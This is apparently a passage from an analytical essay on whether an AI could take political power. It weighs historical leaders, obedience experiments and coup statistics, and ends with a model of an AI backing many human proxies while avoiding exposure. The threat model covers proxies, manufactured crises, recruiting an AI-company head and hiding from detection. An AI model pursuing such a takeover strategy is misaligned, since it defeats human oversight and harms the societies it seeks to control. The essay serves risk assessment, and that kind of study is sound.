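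### What the three men's words did

All three men had help from somebody stronger who expected to make use of them. Papen wanted Hitler's voters, Zinoviev and Kamenev wanted Stalin as an ally against Trotsky, and Toghrul gained in Genghis Khan a capable young commander who brought him plunder. Each patron could have stopped his protégé early on, and each realised too late that he should have. An AI would almost inevitably start out the same way, because people build AIs to be useful to them. The three careers are therefore more relevant to AI than Fodor's objection suggests, though they owed as much to the patrons' misjudgement as to the protégés' skill.

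Each man also had a small circle who knew him well before large numbers of people obeyed him. Röhm, Göring, Molotov, Kaganovich, Bo'orchu and Jelme had worked or fought beside their leaders, and they supplied much of the organisation that made later orders effective. Hitler comes closest to an exception because he spoke to strangers in beer halls, but even there he needed men to guard the door.

The claim that they ruled through words means something different for each of them. In Munich, Hitler persuaded strangers who owed him nothing, which is what Ord's phrase about convincing millions suggests. His speeches won the party 55,000 members, but when he tried to take power with them he ended up in prison. In July 1944 a telephone call from him helped to stop a coup, but by then he was head of state, and the man who took the call knew it. Stalin's letters were instructions to officials who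 already took his orders. Genghis Khan's most valuable words were promises, and people believed them because they had seen what he did with his share of the loot and where he stood in a battle.

An AI would need different things to take each of these routes to power. With Hitler's gift for speaking, it might be able to found a movement, but it would then face the police, as he did. If it held an office like Stalin's, it could perhaps govern by text as he did, without any gift for speaking, but somebody would have to appoint it. It could not share its followers' danger as Genghis did. Even Stalin's letters depended a little on his physical presence, because Kaganovich knew when he opened them that Stalin would be back in Moscow in the autumn.

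## How far people obey a leader who is not in the room

Unlike Stalin, several leaders have given orders to people who did not know when they would see the leader again, and some of those orders decided who governed a country. But when psychologists had the person in charge leave the laboratory, obedience fell sharply. The historical cases seem to weaken Fodor's objection that an AI on a screen would struggle to inspire the conviction people felt for conquerors and dictators, while the experiments seem to support it.

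### Hitler on the telephone

On 20 July 1944 Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb in a conference room at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia and flew back to Berlin, believing it had killed him. His fellow plotters announced Hitler's death to the army and used an existing emergency plan to order troops into Berlin. Major Otto Ernst Remer, who commanded the city's guard battalion, obeyed his superior and began to seal off the government quarter.

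A lieutenant who doubted the story got Remer to see Joseph Goebbels in Berlin. Goebbels said that Hitler was alive and telephoned headquarters to prove it. Hitler asked Remer whether he recognised his voice. Remer did, because Hitler had given him a medal in person some months earlier. Hitler ordered him to crush the revolt and promoted him to colonel. Remer's battalion changed sides, and by early the next morning a firing squad had shot Stauffenberg.

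On 20 July 1944, Hitler spoke to Major Remer by telephone for a few minutes and turned the troops the plotters most needed in central Berlin against them. But Hitler had been head of state for almost ten years, every soldier had sworn an oath to him by name, and Goebbels was standing beside Remer to vouch for the call. Today's software could imitate Hitler's voice well enough to convince Remer, though an impostor would also have had to be on the line that Goebbels chose to ring.

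The plotters also commanded from a distance, sending orders to army districts all over occupied Europe. In Paris, where the military commander was in the plot, soldiers arrested the local SS and security police that evening. Most officers who received these orders had never met Stauffenberg. The orders came through the proper channels in the proper form, which was enough until the officers learned that Hitler was alive. An AI that got into an army's communications might also be obeyed for a few hours, but it would have to finish what it was doing before anyone reached the leader whose authority it was using.

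### Khomeini's cassettes and Erdoğan's video call

Ruhollah Khomeini kept his following for much longer. The Shah of Iran deported him in November 1964, and he spent the next 14 years in Turkey, Iraq and finally a village near Paris. His supporters recorded his sermons and smuggled the cassettes into Iran or played them down the telephone to Tehran, where others made copies. In 1978 he used the recordings to call for strikes and demonstrations and to urge soldiers to desert. The strikes spread to the oil industry, which paid for most government spending. The Shah left in January 1979. Khomeini flew home on 1 February to crowds of millions, and the last of the Shah's governments fell ten days later.

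Many of the young people who marched for Khomeini had been small children when he left Iran and could not remember seeing him. Their parents remembered 1963, when he denounced the Shah in public and his arrest set off riots in which soldiers killed protesters. He was also one of the highest-ranking clerics in the country. His former students preached in mosques all over Iran, and they told their congregations whose voice was on the tapes and where to meet for the next march. People often listened together, so they knew their neighbours had heard the tapes too.

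In Khomeini's first 13 years in exile, his words did not bring down the Shah. By 1978 the economy had turned bad and the Shah had begun to ease his repression of the opposition. Khomeini took advantage of this from abroad, and his distance may even have helped, since the Shah's police could not easily silence a man in France.

On the night of 15 July 2016, while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was on holiday on the Turkish coast, soldiers blocked bridges in Istanbul, and a presenter on state television read out a statement that a "Peace at Home Council" had taken power. Shortly after midnight Erdoğan made a video call to Hande Fırat, a journalist at CNN Türk, who held her phone up to the studio camera. He told people to go out into the squares and to the airports. Thousands did, and more than 200 people died resisting the coup. Imams repeated his appeal from minarets, senior generals came out against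 the plotters, and by morning the coup had failed.

The viewers who went out when Erdoğan asked them to had known him for years. He had been prime minister for 11 years before winning the presidency in 2014 with 51.79 per cent of the vote. Fırat and her channel vouched that the face on the phone was his, and he flew to Istanbul before dawn and appeared in person. The plotters' statement also reached millions of people on screen, but nobody knew who sat on their council, and hardly anyone came out to defend it. The two appeals also differed in other ways, including how many soldiers and policemen each side had, so the comparison proves little by itself. Still, an AI announcing that it had taken charge would look more like the council than like Erdoğan.

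### A dead man's orders

Mullah Omar, the founder of the Taliban, remained its official leader for more than two years after he died. He had gone into hiding when the Americans drove the Taliban from power in late 2001, and he died of tuberculosis on 23 April 2013. A few senior Taliban kept his death secret and went on publishing statements in his name, including greetings for religious holidays. A statement in July 2015 defended peace talks with the Afghan government. Afghan officials announced his death at the end of that month, and the Taliban confirmed it.

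Fighters accepted these statements because of what Omar had done long before. In 1996 he had shown a crowd in Kandahar a cloak that Afghans believe belonged to the Prophet Muhammad, and an assembly of clerics had named him Commander of the Faithful. His deputy, Akhtar Mansur, ran the movement and passed on decisions he attributed to Omar. When Mansur took the title himself in 2015, some commanders who had followed orders issued in Omar's name after his death refused to accept Mansur as leader, and a faction broke away.

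Of the four cases, this one best supports the idea that an AI could lead without a body. Followers obeyed without seeing a face or hearing a voice, and a program could have written the statements. But the statements worked only because Omar had once existed and because Mansur, whom the commanders knew, controlled how the messages reached the front.

All four leaders (counting Omar's deputies as speaking for him) had won their authority earlier, largely in person, and had someone on the spot whom others trusted. They are also famous because people obeyed their orders. In February 1917 Tsar Nicholas II, at army headquarters about 700 kilometres from his capital, telegraphed the commander there to end the disorders by the next day. Troops fired on the crowds, then mutinied, and within a week he had abdicated. He had the highest office in the country and generals to pass on his orders. Perhaps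 he would have done no better in the capital, but the episode shows that people can stop obeying a ruler they have long obeyed, and that a ruler who is far away may be slow to notice.

### Milgram's empty chair

Experiments can isolate the effect of a leader's distance on obedience. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran the best-known ones in 1961 and 1962. He asked volunteers to act as teachers in what he said was a study of memory. The teacher had to give a man in the next room an electric shock for each wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the man was an actor who shouted and begged for them to stop. When the teacher hesitated, an experimenter in a lab coat told him to go on.

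Milgram tried 23 versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against his handwritten data sheets. These are the ones that bear most directly on an absent leader:

| Where the experimenter was | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In the room | 25 of 40 |
| Away, after leaving a telephone number | 9 of 40 |
| Away, after leaving recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
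| Away, after putting another "teacher" in charge | 11 of 20 |
| Away, with another "teacher" only suggesting shocks | 4 of 20 |

In Milgram's experiments, the share of participants who gave every electric shock they were told to give fell from 62.5 to 22.5 per cent when the experimenter left the room and, according to Milgram, gave his orders by telephone. Participants obeyed recorded orders somewhat more often than telephoned ones, but with 40 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. Even the absent experimenter had first met the participants in person to explain the study, which an AI without a body could not do.

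Milgram also noticed that some teachers who took their orders by telephone gave weaker shocks than they were told to, while assuring the experimenter that they were raising the voltage. So one thing the experimenter lost by leaving the room was the ability to see what people did. Cameras would restore that, and an AI could watch a million of them at once. But people watched this way might still not obey as they would with someone standing over them.

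Having someone else in the room seems to have restored much of the obedience lost when the experimenter left. When the departing experimenter gave another teacher the right to choose the shocks, 55 per cent of participants went to the maximum of 450 volts, although they thought this man was a volunteer like themselves. When he only made suggestions, 20 per cent did. The groups were small, but Haslam and colleagues think the explicit command made the difference, since people in all versions of the experiment rarely went to 450 volts unless someone told them to. An AI's human proxy might therefore not need exceptional talent if people believed he had the right to give orders.

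Two other versions of the experiment show how much obedience depends on the people around the participant. When someone else pressed the switch and the participant only read out the questions, 37 of 40 went to the end. Most people in a chain of command likewise pass on or prepare for acts that others carry out. When two fellow teachers refused to continue, only 4 of 40 went to the end, even though the experimenter was in the room.

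### What the critics change

Researchers have criticized Milgram's work on several grounds, including whether his participants believed they were doing harm. The Psychologist reported that Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews the experimenter had recorded straight after the sessions, and found that most participants doubted anyone had been seriously hurt. If they did doubt it, Milgram's figures exaggerate how many people will do real harm on command. Other researchers, writing in Scientific American, reply that when Milgram told participants the truth and asked whether they had believed the shocks were real, the great majority said yes. They also ask why people who knew the shocks were fake would have been so distressed.

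*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy studied the tapes of 136 sessions and found that nobody who went to 450 volts had followed the whole procedure. These participants skipped or spoiled some step in 48.4 per cent of their shocks, often by reading the next question aloud over the learner's screams. Those who eventually refused had broken the rules in only 30.6 per cent of the shocks they gave. The experimenter rarely corrected anyone. Kaposi and Sumeghy therefore doubt that the obedient participants were serving science, and suspect that the experimenter's silence put pressure on people to carry on.

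That conflicts with a popular explanation, engaged followership, which holds that participants continued because they shared the experimenter's scientific aims. Uzelac and Yang, in *Obedience to Authority*, support it with experiments in which appeals to the value of the research kept people going and direct orders did not. If this explanation is right, an absent leader needs a cause that his followers already care about, and an AI could appeal to a cause as well as anyone. If Kaposi and Sumeghy are right, some of the obedience came from the experimenter's silent presence a few feet away, which is much harder to reproduce by text.

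None of these criticisms easily explains why obedience fell when the experimenter left the room. Doubts about the shocks, sloppy procedure and enthusiasm for science should have been about as common among the teachers he instructed by telephone as among those he sat with. Replications have confirmed that people obey an experimenter who is present. Uzelac and Yang report that in 2009 Jerry Burger, who stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons, found that 70 per cent of participants were willing to continue, against 82.5 per cent in Milgram's comparable version. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* reports that 90 per cent of participants in Poland reached 150 volts, or 77.5 per cent among those who had first taught the learner. But these studies kept the experimenter in the room, so the evidence on what happens when he leaves still comes mostly from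 Milgram, who tested a few dozen people more than sixty years ago.

### When a machine gives the orders

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), by Cormier, Newman and colleagues, compared obedience to a human experimenter with obedience to a small, child-like robot. Participants renamed computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes. The researchers had told them twice that they could quit whenever they liked, but if they wanted to stop, either the robot or a person in a lab coat asked them more and more firmly to continue. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 86 per cent obeyed the person and 46 per cent obeyed the robot.

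A hidden operator controlled what the robot said. Some participants seem to have assumed that the robot was malfunctioning when it asked for something odd, or to have treated a human as the one in charge. Human researchers had also introduced the robot in a university laboratory. The 46 per cent figure is therefore much better evidence of how far people obey a machine that other people have given authority than of how far they would obey one that arrived on its own.

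In later work by the same laboratory, *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), about half of the participants obeyed a robot. The researchers detected no effect of the robot's shape: people obeyed a machine that resembled a computer server about as often as the small humanoid. The researchers suggest that how much authority people saw in the machine mattered more than its shape.

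Polish researchers have found smaller gaps between obedience to humans and obedience to robots. In a study that SWPS University published in 2025, 63 per cent of people told to rename files obeyed a robot supervisor, and 75 per cent obeyed a human one. Those under the robot renamed fewer files, 224 on average compared with 355. An earlier Polish team ran a version of Milgram's experiment that stopped at 150 volts, with either a robot or a professor giving the orders. In both groups, 90 per cent obeyed to the end, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of ten or even twenty points.

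*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) compared the effect of a leader's absence with the effect of the leader being a machine. Its 60 participants practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images, and a coach called Alex urged them to keep going each time they wanted to move on. Alex was a person or one of two robots, either beside the participant or on live video from the next room. People kept practising for 15.6 minutes on average with a coach in the room and 11.7 minutes, about a quarter less, with one on video. That difference only just reached statistical significance after the researchers allowed for how long each person had practised beforehand. People kept going for 21.5 minutes with a human coach and for less than 10, under half as long, with either robot. When the researchers repeated the study with air force cadets, whose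 training stresses the chain of command, robots again did worse than people.

An AI that gives orders openly may be at less of a disadvantage when no human leader is in the room either. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Atella-Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 977 Americans were given a pile of coins that disappeared one by one. They could stop the loss at any moment and keep what was left, but the rule was to wait for a signal. The rule served no purpose, and breaking it hurt nobody. When participants believed that ChatGPT had set the rule, 64.3 per cent followed it, compared with 63.9 per cent when they believed that another person had. That person was a stranger on the internet, so the AI was at no disadvantage for being absent. Both also drew authority from the researchers, who paid for the coins.

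Lanz, Briker and Gerpott found in four experiments that employees follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor less often than from a human one, partly because they perceive the AI as having less of a mind. In a test for *When Humans Obey AI*, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o told people to cheat in a dice game, and those who scored higher on a questionnaire about obeying AI cheated more. People also often refuse unethical instructions from human strangers. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, people who received written instructions from another participant to cheat as much as possible often refused, even though they earned money for complying. AI models given the same instructions nearly always complied, so an AI might have more success getting help with wrongdoing from other AI models than from people.

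At work, an AI's instructions carry the employer's authority. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which online workers performed no worse and felt no less motivated under an AI manager than under a human one. People surveyed for the same study nevertheless strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. Workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) described AI systems whose assignments everybody presumed to be correct, so departing from them took effort and explanation. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) makes the general point that an organisation's rules can give authority to a machine's output, even though the machine does not hold authority as a person in the same post would.

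### Strangers and old followers

The experiments tested strangers for about an hour, with little at stake. The historical leaders had held authority for years, and we remember them because people obeyed. Simple arithmetic shows that a single rule could produce both results.

Haslam and colleagues estimated that, with the other features of Milgram's versions held constant, an absent experimenter had about a third of the odds of full obedience that a present one had (a factor of e^−1.14, or 0.32). If the same factor applied to every leader, which is a guess, someone who would obey a stranger in the room with probability 0.625 would obey him at a distance with probability 0.35, as the odds would fall from 5:3 to about 0.53:1. Someone loyal enough to obey a leader in the room with probability 0.99 would still obey at a distance with probability 0.97, as the odds would fall from 99:1 to about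 32:1. The factor is the same in both cases, but an observer would hardly notice its effect on the loyal follower.

The gap widens down a chain of command. If every superior in seven tiers commands loyal people from a distance, 80 per cent of the bottom tier acts, compared with 93 per cent when the superiors are present. In a chain of strangers, the share falls from 3.7 per cent when the superiors are present to 0.06 per cent when they are distant. Almost nobody acts in either case, but distance cuts the number about sixtyfold.

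Nobody has measured whether a leader's absence reduces obedience by the same factor in an old soldier as in a volunteer at Yale, and Nicholas's garrison shows that a leader can misjudge which kind of follower he commands. If the calculation is roughly right, though, the objection that a leader must be present weakens with every follower the AI gains. The objection then depends on whether anyone has ever started out leading people who had not seen him.

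### Leaders nobody had seen

Twelver Shia Muslims, the largest branch of Shia Islam, believe that their twelfth imam went into hiding as a child in 874 and is still alive. For nearly seventy years, four agents in turn said that they were in contact with him. They collected religious payments on his behalf and brought back letters with his rulings. Many historians doubt that he existed. Either way, a large community took instructions from a man whom almost none of them had ever seen. His claim rested on descent from eleven earlier imams, and the community already trusted the agents. The letters stopped when the last agent died in 941 without naming a successor, but Twelvers continued to believe in the imam. Khomeini built his theory of government on this belief, arguing that clerics should rule until the imam returns.

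The anonymous author known as Q came closer to starting from nothing. In October 2017 somebody began posting on the message board 4chan, claiming to hold a high security clearance and to know that President Trump was secretly fighting a ring of powerful child abusers. The mass arrests Q predicted never came, but the posts attracted a very large following, known as QAnon. In June 2020 Q asked followers to take an oath, and many filmed themselves taking it, including Michael Flynn, Trump's first national security adviser. Some followers committed violent crimes, and others joined the invasion of the Capitol in January 2021, although Q had stopped posting the month before.

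Q is the best modern candidate for a leader whom no follower ever knowingly saw, and Q acted only through text, which a program could now write. But Q usually asked little of followers, mostly telling them to do their own research and trust the plan. Q also depended on Trump, whom everybody could see. The posts cast him as the hero, and followers went to his rallies and to the Capitol on his behalf. Q's audience was small until identifiable people explained the posts on YouTube. If Q had announced a separate plan that didn't involve Trump, it is hard to believe that many people would have sworn an oath to it.

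Other unseen authors have had large audiences without commanding them. Fuat Avni was an anonymous Twitter account whose author appeared to have sources close to Erdoğan. The account often announced police raids in Turkey before they happened, and it had as many as 3 million followers. An unseen writer can evidently get people to read and believe him by being right repeatedly, and an AI might do this well. But Fuat Avni's followers mostly just read the posts. Nakamoto likewise persuaded people to use a program without giving anyone orders.

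English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811 onwards signed their threatening letters in the name of General Ludd, a leader who did not exist. The name made scattered bands look like one army, but each band chose its own targets, and nobody could have used the name to stop them.

Under the Khmer Rouge, millions of Cambodians obeyed leaders they could not identify. After the Communists took Phnom Penh in April 1975, they emptied the city and forced its people to work in the fields, giving their orders in the name of Angkar, "the Organisation". For more than two years they did not publicly admit that a Communist party was behind it. A brother of Pol Pot recalled learning who ruled the country when he saw Pol Pot's portrait in a communal dining hall. People obeyed because armed young men in each village would kill those who didn't. Angkar's regional commanders did know who led it,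 and some had spent years in the forest with Pol Pot.

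## How often bids for power succeed and how much luck decides

Chin Peng led the Malayan communists into the jungle in 1948 and fought the British, and then the new Malayan government, for twelve years. Like Pol Pot two decades later, he had a secretive party, a hiding place and plenty of poor villagers to recruit. But he lost and died in exile in 2013. Writers who study Pol Pot to learn how dictators come to power seldom mention Chin Peng.

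The argument from rulers uses Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as examples partly because they won. Choosing cases by their outcome in this way is called selection on success. Such cases alone can't show how often bids for power succeed, or whether the winners were better at seeking power than the losers.

If 10,000 equally able people set out to rule their countries, and each must get through ten crises with an even chance of surviving each one, about ten of them will survive them all. Their biographers will see ten shrewd decisions in a row and call them geniuses, although they were no more able than the others.

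This weakens Alexander's lower-bound argument. A weightlifter who has lifted 200 kilos can usually do it again, but nobody knows whether Hitler could have repeated his rise. If he had one chance in a thousand, we can conclude only that a more skilful AI in his circumstances would have had at least that chance, not that it would have got at least as far as he did. This doesn't affect Ord's claim that a plausible pathway exists, but we also need the odds to know how worried to be.

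Even if the rulers were lucky, greater skill could still greatly improve the odds. Someone who survived each of ten crises with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5 would get through all ten about 11 per cent of the time, roughly a hundred times as often. But some crises depend on things nobody controls, such as a bank failure abroad. If five of the ten were like that, with even odds of surviving each, someone who always survived the other five would still win only one time in 32.

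### What changes when a leader dies

People have long disagreed about how much individual rulers matter. Tolstoy thought they were little more than labels for events they didn't cause, while the Victorian historian Thomas Carlyle thought great men made history. Comparing countries before and after a change of leader makes for a poor test, because a bad economy often helps cause the change. The economists Jones and Olken avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy.

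For each death they compared economic growth in the five years before with growth in the five years after. Growth changed more across these deaths than at other times, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, which suggests that it matters who is in charge. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average, and so better than about five-sixths of the others, raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years that would make a country about 16 per cent richer than it would otherwise have been.

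The effect came from autocracies, and it was strongest where the autocrat faced no political parties or legislature. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies. Showing that leaders matter in general is also much easier than identifying which ones did. In *Leader Value Added* (2020), Easterly and Pennings estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant.

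These results are about what rulers do with power, and they give little evidence about how rulers got it. Someone who came to power by luck could still use it in ways nobody else would have. The results do suggest that an AI using a human proxy could change a great deal by controlling an autocrat without a parliament, and probably much less by controlling an elected prime minister.

The same two economists, Jones and Olken, also studied chance more directly in *Hit or Miss?* (2007, published in a journal in 2009). They collected data on 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Whether someone tries to kill a leader depends on the state of the country, but whether the attempt kills him is largely luck, so they compared successful attempts with failed ones. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an assassin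 killed an autocrat than after one tried and failed. They found no such difference for democratic leaders.

Hitler had this kind of luck more than once. In 1923 the Munich police shot dead the man who was marching arm in arm with him. In November 1939 he left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off, because bad weather had kept him from flying and he had to catch a train. An AI with copies in many places would depend less on such luck, though a human acting as its proxy could still be killed.

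### How often coups succeed

The best statistics on bids for power are about coups. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded. They still update the list, which now includes an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

The surprisingly high success rate of one half depends heavily on how a coup is defined. Powell and Thyne count only illegal and open attempts to remove the chief executive, by soldiers or other members of the state's elite. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet coup of August 1991, which removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, counts as a failure. They excluded 167 reported coups in which nobody had openly moved to take power, most of them plots and rumours, and another 153 that were actually fighting by rebels. Hitler's march in 1923 and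 Lenin's seizure of power in 1917 would not have qualified even if the list went back that far, because neither man belonged to the state he was attacking.

Counting plots as well as attempts lowers the success rate of coups. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a register at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed ones and 281 that never got beyond conspiracy. The success rate is 54 per cent without the conspiracies and 41 per cent with them. Plots that nobody discovered, or that the plotters gave up early, are missing from every list. An officer usually sounds out his friends before he attempts a coup, so the recorded attempts are mostly the ones that looked promising to somebody who knew the army well.

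The success rate also varies over time. Powell and Thyne count 12 of the 18 attempts between 2003 and 2010 as successes, whereas the Pew Research Center reported in 2017 that only a quarter of the 24 attempts so far that decade had succeeded. The two counts use different definitions, and with so few cases a handful of coups can change the rate considerably.

The success rate of coups depends more on the leaders' rank than on which list of coups is used. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, divided 477 attempts into those led by officers inside the political elite and those led by officers outside it. The elite officers were much more likely to succeed. An AI seeking odds of one in two would therefore first have to win over a general or a defence minister, and the success rates don't include the chance of failing to do so.

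Insiders also remove most of the dictators who are overthrown. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik identifies how 303 authoritarian leaders lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Members of their own regimes removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings removed only 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. These figures suggest that a position inside the regime is a more useful route to power than a gift for moving crowds, although they leave out elections, which Hitler used. They also suggest that ruling through a dictator is risky, since his colleagues may remove him.

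Svolik also explains why Stalin's rise was unusual. A leader who starts as the first among equals wants more power, and his allies can stop him only by threatening to overthrow him. Because they can't be sure a rebellion would succeed, they may let him get away with a small power grab. If he gets away with several, he becomes too strong for them to remove. Svolik concludes that such a rise is "both possible and unlikely", since most allies rebel in time or frighten the leader into sharing power. Anybody who studied only Stalin would miss how unlikely it is, because he is one of the few who succeeded.

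### Taking the radio station

Earlier writers treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election among officers, which the more popular side wins. Singh rejects both explanations in *Seizing Power*. He spent 300 hours interviewing coup participants, mostly in Ghana, and assembled data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), a review of the book, reports that most of the officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took.

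If officers mainly want to be on the winning side, seizing a broadcasting station can help plotters more than seizing a barracks. When plotters announce on the only national radio station that their coup has succeeded, each officer knows that every other officer is hearing it too. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh said that this simultaneity is what matters and that Twitter lacks it. A tweet may reach just as many people, but none of them can tell who else has read it.

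It also matters who makes the announcement. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, Singh criticised the Turkish plotters of 2016 for making a newsreader read an anonymous statement. A general who shows his face will probably be shot if he loses, so people infer that he expects to win. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos went on television in uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh thinks the broadcast defeated it.

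The best example of words defeating force is the Soviet coup of 1991. In Orbach's account of Singh's case study, the plotters had much more military power than their opponent Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old men whose troops were deserting in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off the attack on the parliament building. Misinformation helped decide who ruled a nuclear power, and a machine could have written it. But Russians had elected Yeltsin two months earlier, and he was in the parliament building with a crowd outside.

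Orbach thinks Singh goes too far. He notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and the data begin in 1950, which leaves out several important coups. In February 1936 young officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put the rebellion down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. After that, nobody with influence could support the rebels, because both sides believed in the emperor's authority. Expectations decided the outcome here too, but that belief, built over generations, had already determined whose orders people would follow.

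Broadcasting has also changed since the coups in Ghana. The Turkish plotters took over the state broadcaster and CNN Türk and still lost, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out. Edward Luttwak wrote in the revised edition of his handbook *Coup d'État* that plotters now gain little by seizing "the radio station", since even very small countries may have a dozen and social media matter more and more.

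A side can no longer silence its opponent by capturing one building, so each side has to persuade people that it is winning, on many channels at once and within a few hours. An AI that could watch every channel and answer each rumour within seconds would be very useful to a plotter, and just as useful to the government. Small events can also decide the outcome, such as one battalion changing sides or a president finding a working phone. If Singh is right, both skill and luck can strongly affect the result, and even a very capable plotter could not be confident of succeeding.

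### Whether an AI could wait for its luck

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recounts an argument between its writer and a friend in San Francisco. The friend thought the market for power was mostly efficient. In finance, a market is efficient if prices already reflect what traders know, so that nobody can reliably beat it. If power works like this, ambitious people will already have taken any easy route to it. The friend added that society pushes back, because people notice strange events and adapt, whereas software stays the same while a hacker looks for a hole in it. The writer pointed to powerful historical figures and replied that if one of them could gain power, so could a superintelligence.

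The friend's objection explains well why most bids fail. Bavaria banned Hitler from speaking after his failed coup, and governments that survive a coup usually purge their armies. But a market is efficient only relative to the people who trade in it, and someone with a much faster computer could make money for years before the others caught up. Whether an AI would have such an edge depends partly on whether its rivals have AIs too. One commenter on the essay suggested that if AI made everybody more persuasive, more people would compete for power and it would end up more evenly spread. Another thought that the owners of the most expensive machines might end up with nearly all the power.

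The essay's writer then considers the objection that the winners were lucky, and first answers that an AI can wait. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity. In January 1917 he told young socialists in Zurich that people of his age might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution, and less than two months later the Tsar abdicated. His case supports both sides, because he had neither caused nor foreseen the crisis but had a party ready to exploit it. Similarly, Hitler's chance came in January 1933, when Papen wanted to return to government and the Nazis were already losing votes. An AI doesn't grow old, so it could wait longer than either man. But developers usually replace a model within a few years, and more capable rivals would keep appearing.

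An AI might also create the crisis itself. The writer describes much of Leninism as advice on how to unsettle a stable society, and expects AI to cause upheaval anyway, for instance by putting people out of work. This is plausible, but a crisis also gives everyone else an opportunity. Liberals and moderate socialists were the first to take power after the Tsar fell. Lenin took power eight months later, and he needed their mistakes to do it. When the German currency collapsed in 1923, Hitler tried to use the crisis to seize power, but he failed and went to prison.

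As evidence that skill mattered, the writer notes that Lenin and Hitler openly wanted power and wrote about their plans years in advance. Such ambition is rare in general but common among dictators. But if only ambitious people try to take power, every dictator will be ambitious even if luck alone decides who succeeds. It would be more informative to compare the winners with ambitious people who failed, such as Wolfgang Kapp, whose 1920 coup in Berlin collapsed within a week.

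The most interesting reply is that an AI could back many human proxies at once, drop those who got nowhere and put more resources into those who made progress. The German government tried something like this during the First World War. It encouraged the Ottoman sultan to call the world's Muslims to holy war against Germany's enemies, shipped 20,000 rifles to Irish rebels, and let Lenin cross Germany by train on his way home. The call to holy war had little effect, and the British navy intercepted the rifles. But within a year of his journey, Lenin had taken Russia out of the war on Germany's terms. So one success can make up for several failures. But Germany never controlled Lenin, who made peace because his own government needed it and was soon encouraging revolution in Germany.

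The writer also thinks an AI might not need to start with unknown people. If it could win over the head of an AI company, it would gain influence over software that people use almost everywhere. That single bid would have much better odds, but the AI would have to persuade someone with more reason than most people to be on guard.

### A hundred proxies

Suppose an AI backs 100 proxies, each with a 1 per cent chance of taking power, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

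1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Someone with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will probably succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Human plotters can't try that many times, because a failed coup usually ends in prison, exile or death.

Now suppose that the AI makes its bids one after another, and that each failed bid has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it and ending the whole effort. Let *P* be the chance that it ever succeeds. Either the first bid works, or it fails without exposing the AI and the AI is back where it started:

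*P* = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95 × *P*

This gives *P* = 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 17 per cent. On average the effort ends after about 17 bids, so the AI rarely makes all 100. The next table gives the chance of success within 100 bids for other values.

| Chance that a failed bid exposes the AI | If each bid succeeds 1% of the time | If each bid succeeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% | 44% | 84% |
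| 5% | 17% | 51% |
| 20% | 5% | 21% |

Except where exposure is very unlikely, the result depends mainly on how the chance of winning compares with the chance of getting caught. An AI that was no better than human plotters at winning could still be dangerous if it was much better at hiding. Catching failed attempts more often could also help a lot. Catching one failure in five instead of one in twenty would cut the AI's chance of eventually winning from 17 to 5 per cent, without making any single bid harder.

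Making all 100 bids at once would not avoid the problem. If each bid carries a 5 per cent risk of exposing the AI, the chance that at least one does so is more than 99 per cent. Its success would then depend on one of its proxies winning before anybody worked out who was behind the others.

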